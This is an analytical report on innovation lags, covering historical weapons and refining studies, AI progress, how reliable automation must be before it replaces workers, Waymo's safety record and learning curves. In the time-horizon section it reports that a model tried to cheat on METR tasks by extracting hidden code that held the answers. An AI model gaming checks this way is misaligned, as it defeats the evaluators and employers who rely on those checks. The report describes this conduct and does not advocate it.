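Kohli and colleagues admit that both of their dates contain errors. Most products keep changing, so it is hard to say when their inventors finished them, and the sales dates come from histories that may be wrong. Thirteen of their products also appear in the list by Bayus and colleagues, and the dates can differ widely. For the vacuum cleaner, Kohli and colleagues date substantial sales from 1908, whereas Bayus and colleagues date the start of the market to 1911 and its takeoff to 1934. For seven of the 13 products, Kohli and colleagues place substantial sales before the first sale listed by Bayus and colleagues. Some of these conflicts may arise because one study dates a home version and the other an earlier commercial one.

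All 13 products had substantial sales before takeoff, often decades before. The 8.3-year average therefore ends closer to when a product first has a real market than to when it reaches a mass market.

Studies can also agree by coincidence. Gross and colleagues give 23 years for the car, and so do Bento and Wilson, but they measure different periods. Gross and colleagues count the years before the Model T. Bento and Wilson start with Karl Benz's cars in 1888 and stop in 1911, when cars reached 2.5 percent of their potential American market, so their 23 years come after the first sales.

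The results for Danish wind power are much further apart. Bento and Wilson's main estimate is 15 years, from 1977 to 1992, while Gross and colleagues give 40, from 1957 to 1997. Bento and Wilson's widest dates, which start with the first wind turbine in 1887, give 115 years. None of these figures is a mistake, but a forecaster could support very different views of how fast energy technologies spread by choosing among them.

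Gross and colleagues count the fifteen years of the European restriction on gas power as time after market introduction, although they date the British introduction of the new gas turbines to 1990, when the restriction ended. Counting those years as time before introduction would alone lower the median for the later period from 18 years to 16.

### Whether the waits have become shorter

If lags have been shrinking steadily, old averages would overstate the wait for a new technology. The evidence that lags have shrunk is stronger for the years after the first sale than for the years before it.

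In data from Bayus and colleagues, the 15 markets that began by 1941 took a mean of 19 years to reach takeoff, and the 15 that began from 1946 onward took nine. Part of this drop could come from how the researchers chose their sample, because a product that went on sale in 1984 and was as slow as the electric blanket would not have taken off until 2021, too late for a list drawn up around 2000. But the eight products that went on sale between 1946 and 1960 had at least 40 years to take off, and they still averaged only 11. Golder and Tellis also found that products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner. Kohli and colleagues found that newer products reached peak sales in less time, although they had to leave out four of the most recent products, which had not yet peaked.

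The time before the first sale shows little sign of having changed over the years. Kohli and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between a product's launch year and the length of its wait for substantial sales. In the Battelle study, the three innovations completed after 1960 averaged 19 years, slightly more than the average for all nine. Gross and colleagues noticed that their newer technologies had mostly developed and spread faster, but they wanted a larger sample before calling it a trend.

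## Research and engineering after the invention

Some of the technical work between an invention and its first sale is research into why something works or fails, and some is engineering to make a known design cheaper, stronger and repeatable. It matters which one caused a delay, because a company can often speed up engineering by spending more on it, while a research question may stay open for years however many people work on it.

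The historical averages combine research and engineering, so studies that work backward from finished products give better evidence. Two American studies did this in the 1960s. One, on weapons, found mostly engineering aimed at a known goal, while the other found mostly research with no practical aim.

### Tracing products back to their sources

The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research money had produced better weapons. For *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists examined twenty recent weapons and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Each team compared a system with the older one that had done roughly the same job, listed the new technology, and traced it back to "events", each of which was a novel idea together with the work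 of examining or testing it. The teams had about three months for each system and found 710 events.

About 91 percent of the events were technology and 9 percent were science. About two events, or 0.3 percent, came from undirected research, which aims to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. In 61 percent of the events, the people involved were working toward a specific weapon requirement. Directed basic research reached a weapon system about nine years after the idea, while some undirected research took twenty years or more.

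These findings worried the National Science Foundation, which paid for undirected research. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, the foundation raised concerns about a draft, and the final version dropped a sentence that called the contribution of recent undirected research very small. The foundation also commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES.

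TRACES followed five innovations back, in some cases to the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen gas for study). About 70 percent of the events it recorded were "nonmission" research, roughly what the Hindsight teams called undirected, and this work peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation. The ferrite history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues, with gaps of many years, through work on ceramics, telecommunications and magnetic theory. It is busiest in the 1930s and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers began using ferrites.

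Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War. For the Polaris missile, which entered service in 1960, they could count at most fifteen years of work, so they left out any research done twenty or thirty years earlier.

The choice of products also mattered. Hindsight's systems were mostly improved versions of older ones, and the teams left out everything that the old and new versions shared. Two of the systems were nuclear warheads, but the 1938 discovery of fission could not count because it came too early and because earlier warheads also relied on it. Several of the TRACES innovations had no close predecessor, so there was no shared technology to leave out.

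Counting events also hides how much each one mattered. The transistor was one of the few Hindsight events in basic science, and it counted no more than a minor component. Both studies also reached conclusions that supported their own sponsors' budgets, which is a reason to treat each with some caution.

Still, the findings are compatible, because new science probably matters most for the first product of its kind and engineering for the versions that follow. Looking further back might not have changed the Hindsight result much, because there were fewer events toward the start of the period.

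Most of the nonmission research in TRACES happened before the invention, when nobody had a working product, so it isn't part of the innovation lag. The nine years in Hindsight are a better guide to how long work takes once somebody has a definite idea, although the customer was a military with a large budget.

### Houdry's nine years

Cracking splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that can serve as gasoline. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) dated nine commercial cracking processes and estimated what most of them had cost. The history of one, developed by the French inventor Eugene Houdry, shows what engineering after an invention can involve.

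Refiners in the 1920s cracked oil with heat and pressure. Houdry thought a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, would work better. He began his research after the First World War and first made gasoline from a heavy oil this way in 1927.

Houdry had a reaction that worked but no plant that could run it commercially. Cracking leaves carbon on the catalyst, and the carbon has to be burned off before the catalyst can be reused. Houdry's process did both jobs in the same vessel, alternating between cracking oil and burning off carbon. The equipment was hard to design and expensive. Houdry and his associates spent about $3 million, and in the early 1930s he looked for backers. Socony-Mobil and Sun Oil joined him in setting up the Houdry Process Corporation, whose costs Enos puts at $11 million. The first commercial plant opened in 1936, nine years after the invention.

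The design still had an obvious weakness because cracking and burning off carbon work best under different conditions, and the flows were difficult to synchronize. Engineers at Socony-Mobil, with help from Houdry's company, gave each job its own vessel and moved the catalyst between them on an endless chain of buckets. That version began operating in 1944. By 1950, they had replaced the buckets with a stream of gas.

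Rival oil companies did not want to depend on Houdry's patents, so a group led by Standard Oil of New Jersey developed the Fluid process, in which gas blown through a powdered catalyst makes it flow like a liquid. A consultant, W. W. Odell, had filed for a patent on the general idea in 1929 but did not apply it to cracking until 1936. Most of the development took place between 1938 and 1942 and cost at least $30 million. The lag was thirteen years, including about five of intensive work.

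| Process | Invention | First commercial operation | Lag in years | Estimated development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton | 1889 | 1913 | 24 | $0.2 million |
| Holmes-Manley | 1909 | 1920 | 11 | No estimate |
| Dubbs | 1909 | 1922 | 13 | $7 million |
| Tube and Tank | 1909 | 1922 | 13 | $3.5 million |
| Cross | 1915 | 1920 | 5 | $0.5 million |
| Houdry | 1927 | 1936 | 9 | $11 million |
| Fluid | 1929 | 1942 | 13 | At least $30 million |
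| Separate vessels, bucket chain | 1936 | 1944 | 8 | At least $3.5 million |
| Separate vessels, gas lift | 1937 | 1950 | 13 | At least $1.5 million |

The median lag is thirteen years. The mean is about twelve by the dates in the table, although Enos reports 12.8. The lag depends heavily on the starting date. For the Burton process, it is 24 years counted from a British patent on cracking under pressure. Enos also lists a second invention for the process, in 1910, when William Burton of Standard Oil of Indiana worked out which part of the crude oil to crack and designed the apparatus. Counted from then, the lag is three years.

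Enos also collected dates for 35 products and processes across many industries, from the spinning jenny to xerography. Their mean lag was 13.6 years, but the median was only eight, because a few long lags, such as the fluorescent lamp's 79 years, raise the mean. These lags are shorter than most of the averages in the other historical studies. One likely reason is that Enos started counting when someone first conceived of a product in roughly its commercial form, which leaves out much of the earlier research. The lags also seemed shorter when inventors tried to commercialize their own inventions.

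Much of the engineering came after the first sale. Enos calls the period up to the first commercial plant the alpha phase and the period of improvement after it the beta phase. In the beta phase, refiners built larger plants, borrowed advances from other industries and became more skilled. In 1913 the Burton process needed 56 hours of labor to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport. By 1922 it needed 9.1 hours. The first version of its successor, Tube and Tank, needed more labor, 12.3 hours, but less fuel and capital. By 1938 refiners had cut its labor to 4.4 hours.

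According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942 and took fifty years of improvements to reach its potential. So a company could sell a new process once it was good enough to compete, even if it was unfinished.

### AI research after the first sale

Houdry did his basic research on catalysis before there was anything to sell, whereas AI companies have been selling language models since 2020 while continuing to change how they make them. The clearest example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT.

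AI progress appears to have sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index of many AI tests has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found nearly the same change with a similar method, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The timing is only a rough match, since the acceleration seems to start some months before the first reasoning model. Ho and colleagues' method also gave false alarms in 38 percent of trials on simulated data that contained no acceleration.

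Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from better methods. Algorithmic progress, as they define it, is a fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 tests, and assumed this relationship:

*C = k log F + b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, *k* is how much capability grows with computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share the same methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, they found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so each year developers needed about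 a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability.

This figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from no improvement to fiftyfold. Using only LLaMA 2 would give fourfold, and using only LLaMA 3.1 would give twentyfold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* instead estimates sixtyfold for developers catching up with abilities others have already reached, although the discussion of it includes reasons to think this is too high.

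Gains from better methods are also hard to separate from gains from more computation. In experiments described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older network design in small training runs and 28 times as efficient in runs a hundred times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some methods make results worse at small scale. A developer may therefore have to try an idea in a large, expensive training run to learn whether it works, much as an oil company had to try a process in a pilot plant. AI research is still faster than refinery research.

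The estimate also does not cleanly separate research from engineering, since a more efficient training method may come from a new idea or from patiently adjusting an old one. It misses some engineering entirely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping ever larger groups of chips fully busy takes a lot of work, but a company that only manages this would seem to have made no algorithmic progress.

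Developers' own figures also point to large gains from better methods. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

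Kaplan also separates two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures its prediction error. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and does not affect that number. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of the Claude Sonnet model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the tests used different settings, but they suggest that much of the recent improvement came from work done on models after pretraining, while earlier versions were already on sale.

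### Whether the main invention has already happened

One reading of this record is that the research stage is largely behind AI. The transformer, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning would then be a known design, and the remaining work would resemble what refiners did on the Burton process between 1913 and 1922.

Results from 2025 and 2026 fit this view fairly well. Between August 2025 and June 2026, eight models in a row set a new record on Epoch AI's index, raising the best score from 150 to 162. All eight were reasoning models, so scores kept rising without a new type of model. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, with steady progress before and after each change. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning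 later, in which case its jump came from a known method spreading between companies.

A competing explanation for the later jump is that AI systems now do part of the research. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

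Alternatively, the invention that matters may not have happened yet. If that invention is a system that can do an office employee's work unsupervised, and current systems lack some ability it requires, then today's chatbots and coding assistants are products of an earlier invention, and the lag between invention and commercial use has not begun.

One piece of evidence for this is how long a task AI systems can complete dependably, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, puts this at a little over an hour for the best public models if they have to succeed 80 percent of the time. According to the essay, the figure increasingly reflects unusual tasks rather than ordinary software work. Reasoning models are further evidence, because they show that a new research step can still matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues calculated that a forecast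 made in September 2024 by extending the existing trend would have been too low for the following year.

Claims about what AI cannot do have gone out of date quickly, though. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues judged the hardest tests to be well beyond the best models, but suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty. The best score on Epoch AI's index then rose from 155 to 162 in six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the testing organization METR, reported in November that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and had become harder to measure. Failure on a test today is therefore weak evidence that models will still fail it in a year.

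The first reading seems right for products like those already on sale, where developers are improving a design that works. The second could still be right for a system that replaces an office worker, but it does not by itself support a forecast of several decades. The historical averages mostly start at or near the invention, so they don't measure how long the missing research would take. TRACES might suggest twenty or thirty years, but that figure is for research done with no product in mind. The nine years in Hindsight are a closer comparison because AI companies know what they are looking for, though that figure also includes the time it took to fit a result into a weapon.

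Once AI researchers find something that works, it can reach customers very quickly. OpenAI began selling its first reasoning model the day it announced the model, presumably some months after getting a working version. Houdry, by comparison, needed nine years to get from his first gasoline to his first commercial plant.

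## How reliable automation must be before it replaces workers

AI companies can sell a new model on the day they announce it, but a buyer may still need a person to supervise it. Suppose a program processes 98 of every 100 invoices correctly. If nobody knows which two are wrong, somebody has to check all 100, and the firm saves much less than 98 percent of the labor. Making a system that usually works reliable enough to run unsupervised takes engineering, and it is not clear that software skips this stage.

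Reliability is the share of repeated, varied attempts at a task that succeed. The reliability a firm needs depends on how long the job is and how much a mistake costs.

### Errors over many steps

Most jobs take many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance *P* that all *n* steps succeed is

*P = pⁿ*

If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37 percent of the time. For the whole job to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99 percent of the time, so errors per step have to fall a hundredfold.

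The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that failing at one step or task doesn't make failure at another more likely. But AI errors seem to cluster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

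When errors cluster in certain jobs, long jobs succeed more often than the formula predicts. If a system makes no errors on nine jobs out of ten but gets 10 percent of the steps wrong on the tenth, it still averages 99 percent per step. Yet it finishes about 90 percent of 100-step jobs, not the 37 percent the formula predicts. Clustering also makes retries less useful. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, and an automatic check could spot the successes, five attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. But if the system always fails on a third of the tasks, retries can't raise its success rate above two-thirds.

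The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Coding agents do, by running tests, reading the error messages and trying again. If an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its own errors, the chance of getting through each step rises to

*1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)*

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and fixes 90 percent of its errors, each step ends up correct 99.9 percent of the time, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If the agent fixed 99 percent of its errors, the job would succeed 99 percent of the time. Spotting and fixing more errors can therefore help as much as making fewer, but only while the errors are reversible. A programmer can discard a bad edit, for example, but a collision can't be undone.

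### When replacing a worker pays

Workers make mistakes too, so an employer has no reason to insist on perfection. Let *h* be the worker's error rate, *m* the machine's, *w* the cost of having the worker do one task, *c* the cost of having the machine do it, and *L* the loss from one error. The worker then costs *w + hL* per task and the machine costs *c + mL*. The machine is cheaper if

*m < h + (w − c) / L*

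To replace a worker, a machine must have an error rate below the worker's error rate plus a margin equal to the labor cost saved per task divided by the loss per error.

Suppose a task costs $20 when a worker does it and $1 when a machine does it, and the worker gets 1 percent of tasks wrong. If an error costs $100, the machine is cheaper overall as long as it errs less than 20 percent of the time. If an error costs $1,000, the threshold drops to 2.9 percent. At $100,000 per error, it is about 1.02 percent, so the machine has to be practically as accurate as the worker.

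Paying someone to check the results changes the sums. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches nine errors in ten, and redoing a caught task by hand costs $20. An error that would have cost $1,000 now costs $118 on average, because only one in ten still causes the full loss. The highest error rates at which the machine pays are then:

| Loss per error | No checking | Checking the machine only | Checking the machine or the worker |
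|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.9 percent | 20.3 percent | 17.1 percent |
| $100,000 | 1.02 percent | 10.1 percent | 1.19 percent |

When errors cost fairly little, checking makes even an error-prone machine worth using. At $100,000 per error, the 10.1 percent is misleading, because an employer with that much at stake would check the worker too. To compete with a checked worker, the machine again has to come close to the human error rate.

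The firm also still needs people to check the machine's work. If checking a $20 task takes $5 of labor, one checker can cover the work of about four people, so the machine replaces at most three of them. If checking takes as long as doing the task, as it might for a legal argument, the machine saves no labor. Checkers may also get worse as the machine improves, since people who rarely find mistakes tend to stop looking carefully.

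### Self-driving cars

Driving is a hard case because the only useful check is a person watching the road for the whole trip, and that person costs as much as a driver. A taxi company saves nothing until its cars can run without that person.

In the late 1980s Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich built a van that used cameras to steer itself along empty roads. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the pedals. A person had to steer the rest, and because nobody knew in advance when that would happen, someone had to be ready to take the wheel for the whole trip.

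Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where the taxi company Waymo operates, by the company's estimate. The minivan that crossed the country in 1995 needed a person to steer for about two percent of the distance, or 18,000 miles in every million, though needing a person to steer is not the same as crashing. Engineers spent much of the next 25 years closing that gap in reliability. In 2015 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, let a blind man ride alone through Austin, Texas. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. The lag between invention and commercial use is 25 years if the minivan counts as a working invention, and five years if the count starts with the Austin ride.

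Waymo's growth was slow at first. Its cars did not complete their first million miles without a human driver until early 2023, and they had two collisions serious enough for a police report in those miles (Waymo, 2023). Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*). In September 2026 California alone had about 357,000 a week, as Hubbard calculates from state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). By then the service was open in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) or, by another count, 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026).

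By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |

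Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48 percent, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

These are Waymo's own figures, and the transportation reporter Hawkins notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. But the figures are based on crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators, and Waymo publishes a list of the reports it used so that others can repeat the analysis. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to police. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

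Empty cars may also improve the injury figures. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. But airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent, so this probably explains little of the difference. There is still little data on deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles at that rate would bring only about three.

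Under the break-even rule, Waymo could have launched with much less safe cars. If a driver costs $1 a mile and a serious crash costs $10 million (both round numbers for illustration), a driverless car could have 0.31 serious crashes per million miles, about 50% more than human drivers have, and still break even. But driverless cars need licences, and few cities would accept that crash rate, since the company would keep the savings while other road users suffered the injuries. The rule works best when the firm that saves on labor also pays for the mistakes.

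Waymo still needs some human workers. It plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will need more remote operators to do so, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The service can still save labor, presumably because one remote operator can help many cars.

The 25-year timeline for self-driving cars is probably too long for most office work. A car has to react within seconds, but an accountant can check a report the next morning and send it back. The comparison fits better for jobs where mistakes cause immediate harm, such as controlling machinery.

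### Consistency tests

Most AI tests record whether a model gets a question right once, which measures ability better than reliability. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) put each question to a model 100 times and applied four standards: right every time, right at least 90 times, right more than half the time, or right at least once, which allows 99 wrong answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variations. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on this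 stricter measure, 92.4 percent (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). The chain formula predicts a drop of this kind, since four independent tries at 97 percent each all succeed only 89 percent of the time.

These scores probably understate how dependable the models are on easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and such a failure would look absurd. An employer would also want to compare a model with actual workers, who also make mistakes on repetitive tasks.

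The errors are unevenly distributed, which matters more than the average when choosing jobs to automate. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual tasks than on text. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a wider gap on harder visual tasks. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine of its 85 items, which include counting faces in a picture. Three people averaged 96 percent. Both results suggest that work that depends on looking closely will need human checkers for longer than work with text, although developers have released stronger models since July.

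Agents have the same trouble over longer tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) reported that reliability had improved less than accuracy, and that agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Larger models were generally better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right, but often less consistent from run to run.

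Good calibration would make checking cheaper. Suppose a system flags 10% of its tasks as doubtful, and those tasks contain 90% of its errors. In the earlier example, having a person redo only the flagged tasks would cost an average of $2 per task, compared with $5 for checking everything.

Models seem to be getting better at handling reworded requests. The February study found that many still made mistakes when someone reworded a request. In August, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that rewording made little difference to four models on reasoning problems. The two studies used different tasks, so this may not be real progress. All four models still failed when instructions conflicted or a question rested on an impossible premise. Both situations come up regularly in office work, and a competent employee would ask what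 was meant.

### Task length at different success rates

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five.

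The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR gives no 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that most of the errors leading models made on several older tests came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions.

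GPT-5's two published horizons do allow a rough extrapolation. METR's curve is logistic, so the chance of success on a task of length *t* can be written as

*P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)*

where *H* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.81, which gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 | Basis |
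|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80 percent | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90 percent | 9 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99 percent | 30 seconds | Extrapolated |
| 99.9 percent | 2 seconds | Extrapolated |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the data and could easily be wrong by a large factor. But they show why an agent that can often complete a two-hour task may still need supervision on one-minute tasks.

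Horizons have lengthened quickly at both success rates. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, reached an 80 percent horizon of three hours and six minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's figure about nine months earlier (Blockchain.News, *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*). In November, METR reported that the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

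The estimates have become less precise as the models have outgrown the tests. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Employers who rely on automatic checks have the same problem, since a model may learn to pass a check without doing the work.

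The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. METR's human testers lack the background an experienced employee would have, so a task that takes them a week would take that employee less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with work that has no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

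*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of test scores, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### How long each further nine takes

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on self-driving until 2022, argues that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. If so, a convincing demonstration, which may need only 90 percent reliability, comes early in a long process. The history of self-driving cars fits this pattern well.

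METR's curve also fits the pattern of each nine taking about the same time, but at a much faster pace. In the extrapolation for GPT-5, going from 90 to 99 percent reliability on tasks of the same length requires the time horizon to double a little over four times, and so does going from 99 to 99.9 percent. At 3.6 months per doubling, each nine takes about 15 months. If the best models can now do a 40-hour task half the time, and their curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, they can do a task of eight or nine minutes with 99 percent reliability. Doing an eight-hour task with 99 percent reliability would then be about 21 months away, and with 99.9 percent about three years.

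This calculation depends on the trend holding, but recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would be more than 40 hours, about a working week. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast looked much too conservative, because the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The plausible range for that model was wide, however, from about five hours to 66.

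The trend covers work whose results a computer can check. Reinforcement learning improves models fastest on such work because training needs a clear signal of success. Work that has to be assessed by judgment is harder to train on and to check, and nobody has shown a comparable trend in how long it takes to add a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. Jobs that mix both kinds of work will probably still need a person for the judgment long after AI can do the rest reliably.

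Firms can use AI before it is reliable enough to replace workers. A reader's comment under Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* describes how programmers can run an agent that succeeds half the time, keep the good results and discard the rest. The same agent would be a disaster if its output went straight to customers, and the commenter suggests a threshold somewhere between 95 and 99.9 percent for that use. The commenter gives no evidence for those numbers, but the break-even rule supports the distinction, since an error that reaches a customer can cost far more than a discarded draft.

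AI research may be the most valuable example of AI speeding up work without replacing the workers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the recent speedup at Anthropic to be between 1.3 and three times, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it. METR also warns that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is right, AI is already changing the pace of an industry while skilled people still review its work.

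Limited reliability can delay the replacement of workers without delaying commercial use. Companies sell coding agents that still make frequent mistakes, and the income can help pay for making them more reliable. Waymo, by contrast, saved no labor until it removed the driver, so it spent years paying for both the car and the person in it.

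## Manufacturing and distribution, and how software skips them

Once a product works well enough to sell, a company has to make it in quantity and get it to buyers. A trained AI model skips most of this work, because copies cost almost nothing and people can use the model on devices they already own. But each answer takes computing power and electricity, so AI costs more to supply than ordinary software, which is nearly free. Robots and other machines that contain AI still have to be built in factories.

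### From prototype to shop

Scale-up often starts with a pilot plant, a small version of the factory that engineers build to find out what goes wrong at larger volumes. Problems usually appear because size changes how a process behaves. A tank ten times as wide and ten times as tall as a laboratory flask holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the surface. A mixture that stayed cool in the flask may therefore overheat in the tank.

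The company also needs tooling, meaning the molds and machines built for that one product, and suppliers who can deliver every material in volume. It has to raise the yield, the share of its output good enough to use. A chip maker that throws away half its chips pays twice as much for each good one. Then wholesalers have to stock the product and shops have to sell it.

Building a factory takes time no matter how many people want the product, but cost often causes the longer delay. The first units are expensive, so few people buy them, and the company makes too few to learn how to make them more cheaply.

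### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that airplanes became cheaper to build in a regular way as manufacturers built more of them. This relationship is the learning curve, also known as Wright's law. In the form that *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) uses, it is roughly

*C(n) = C₁ × n^(−α)*

where *C₁* is the cost of the first unit, *C(n)* is the unit cost once the company has made *n* units in total, and *α* is how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by the same fraction, the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−α). Engineers even use the formula to estimate the future cost of fusion power plants, as in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

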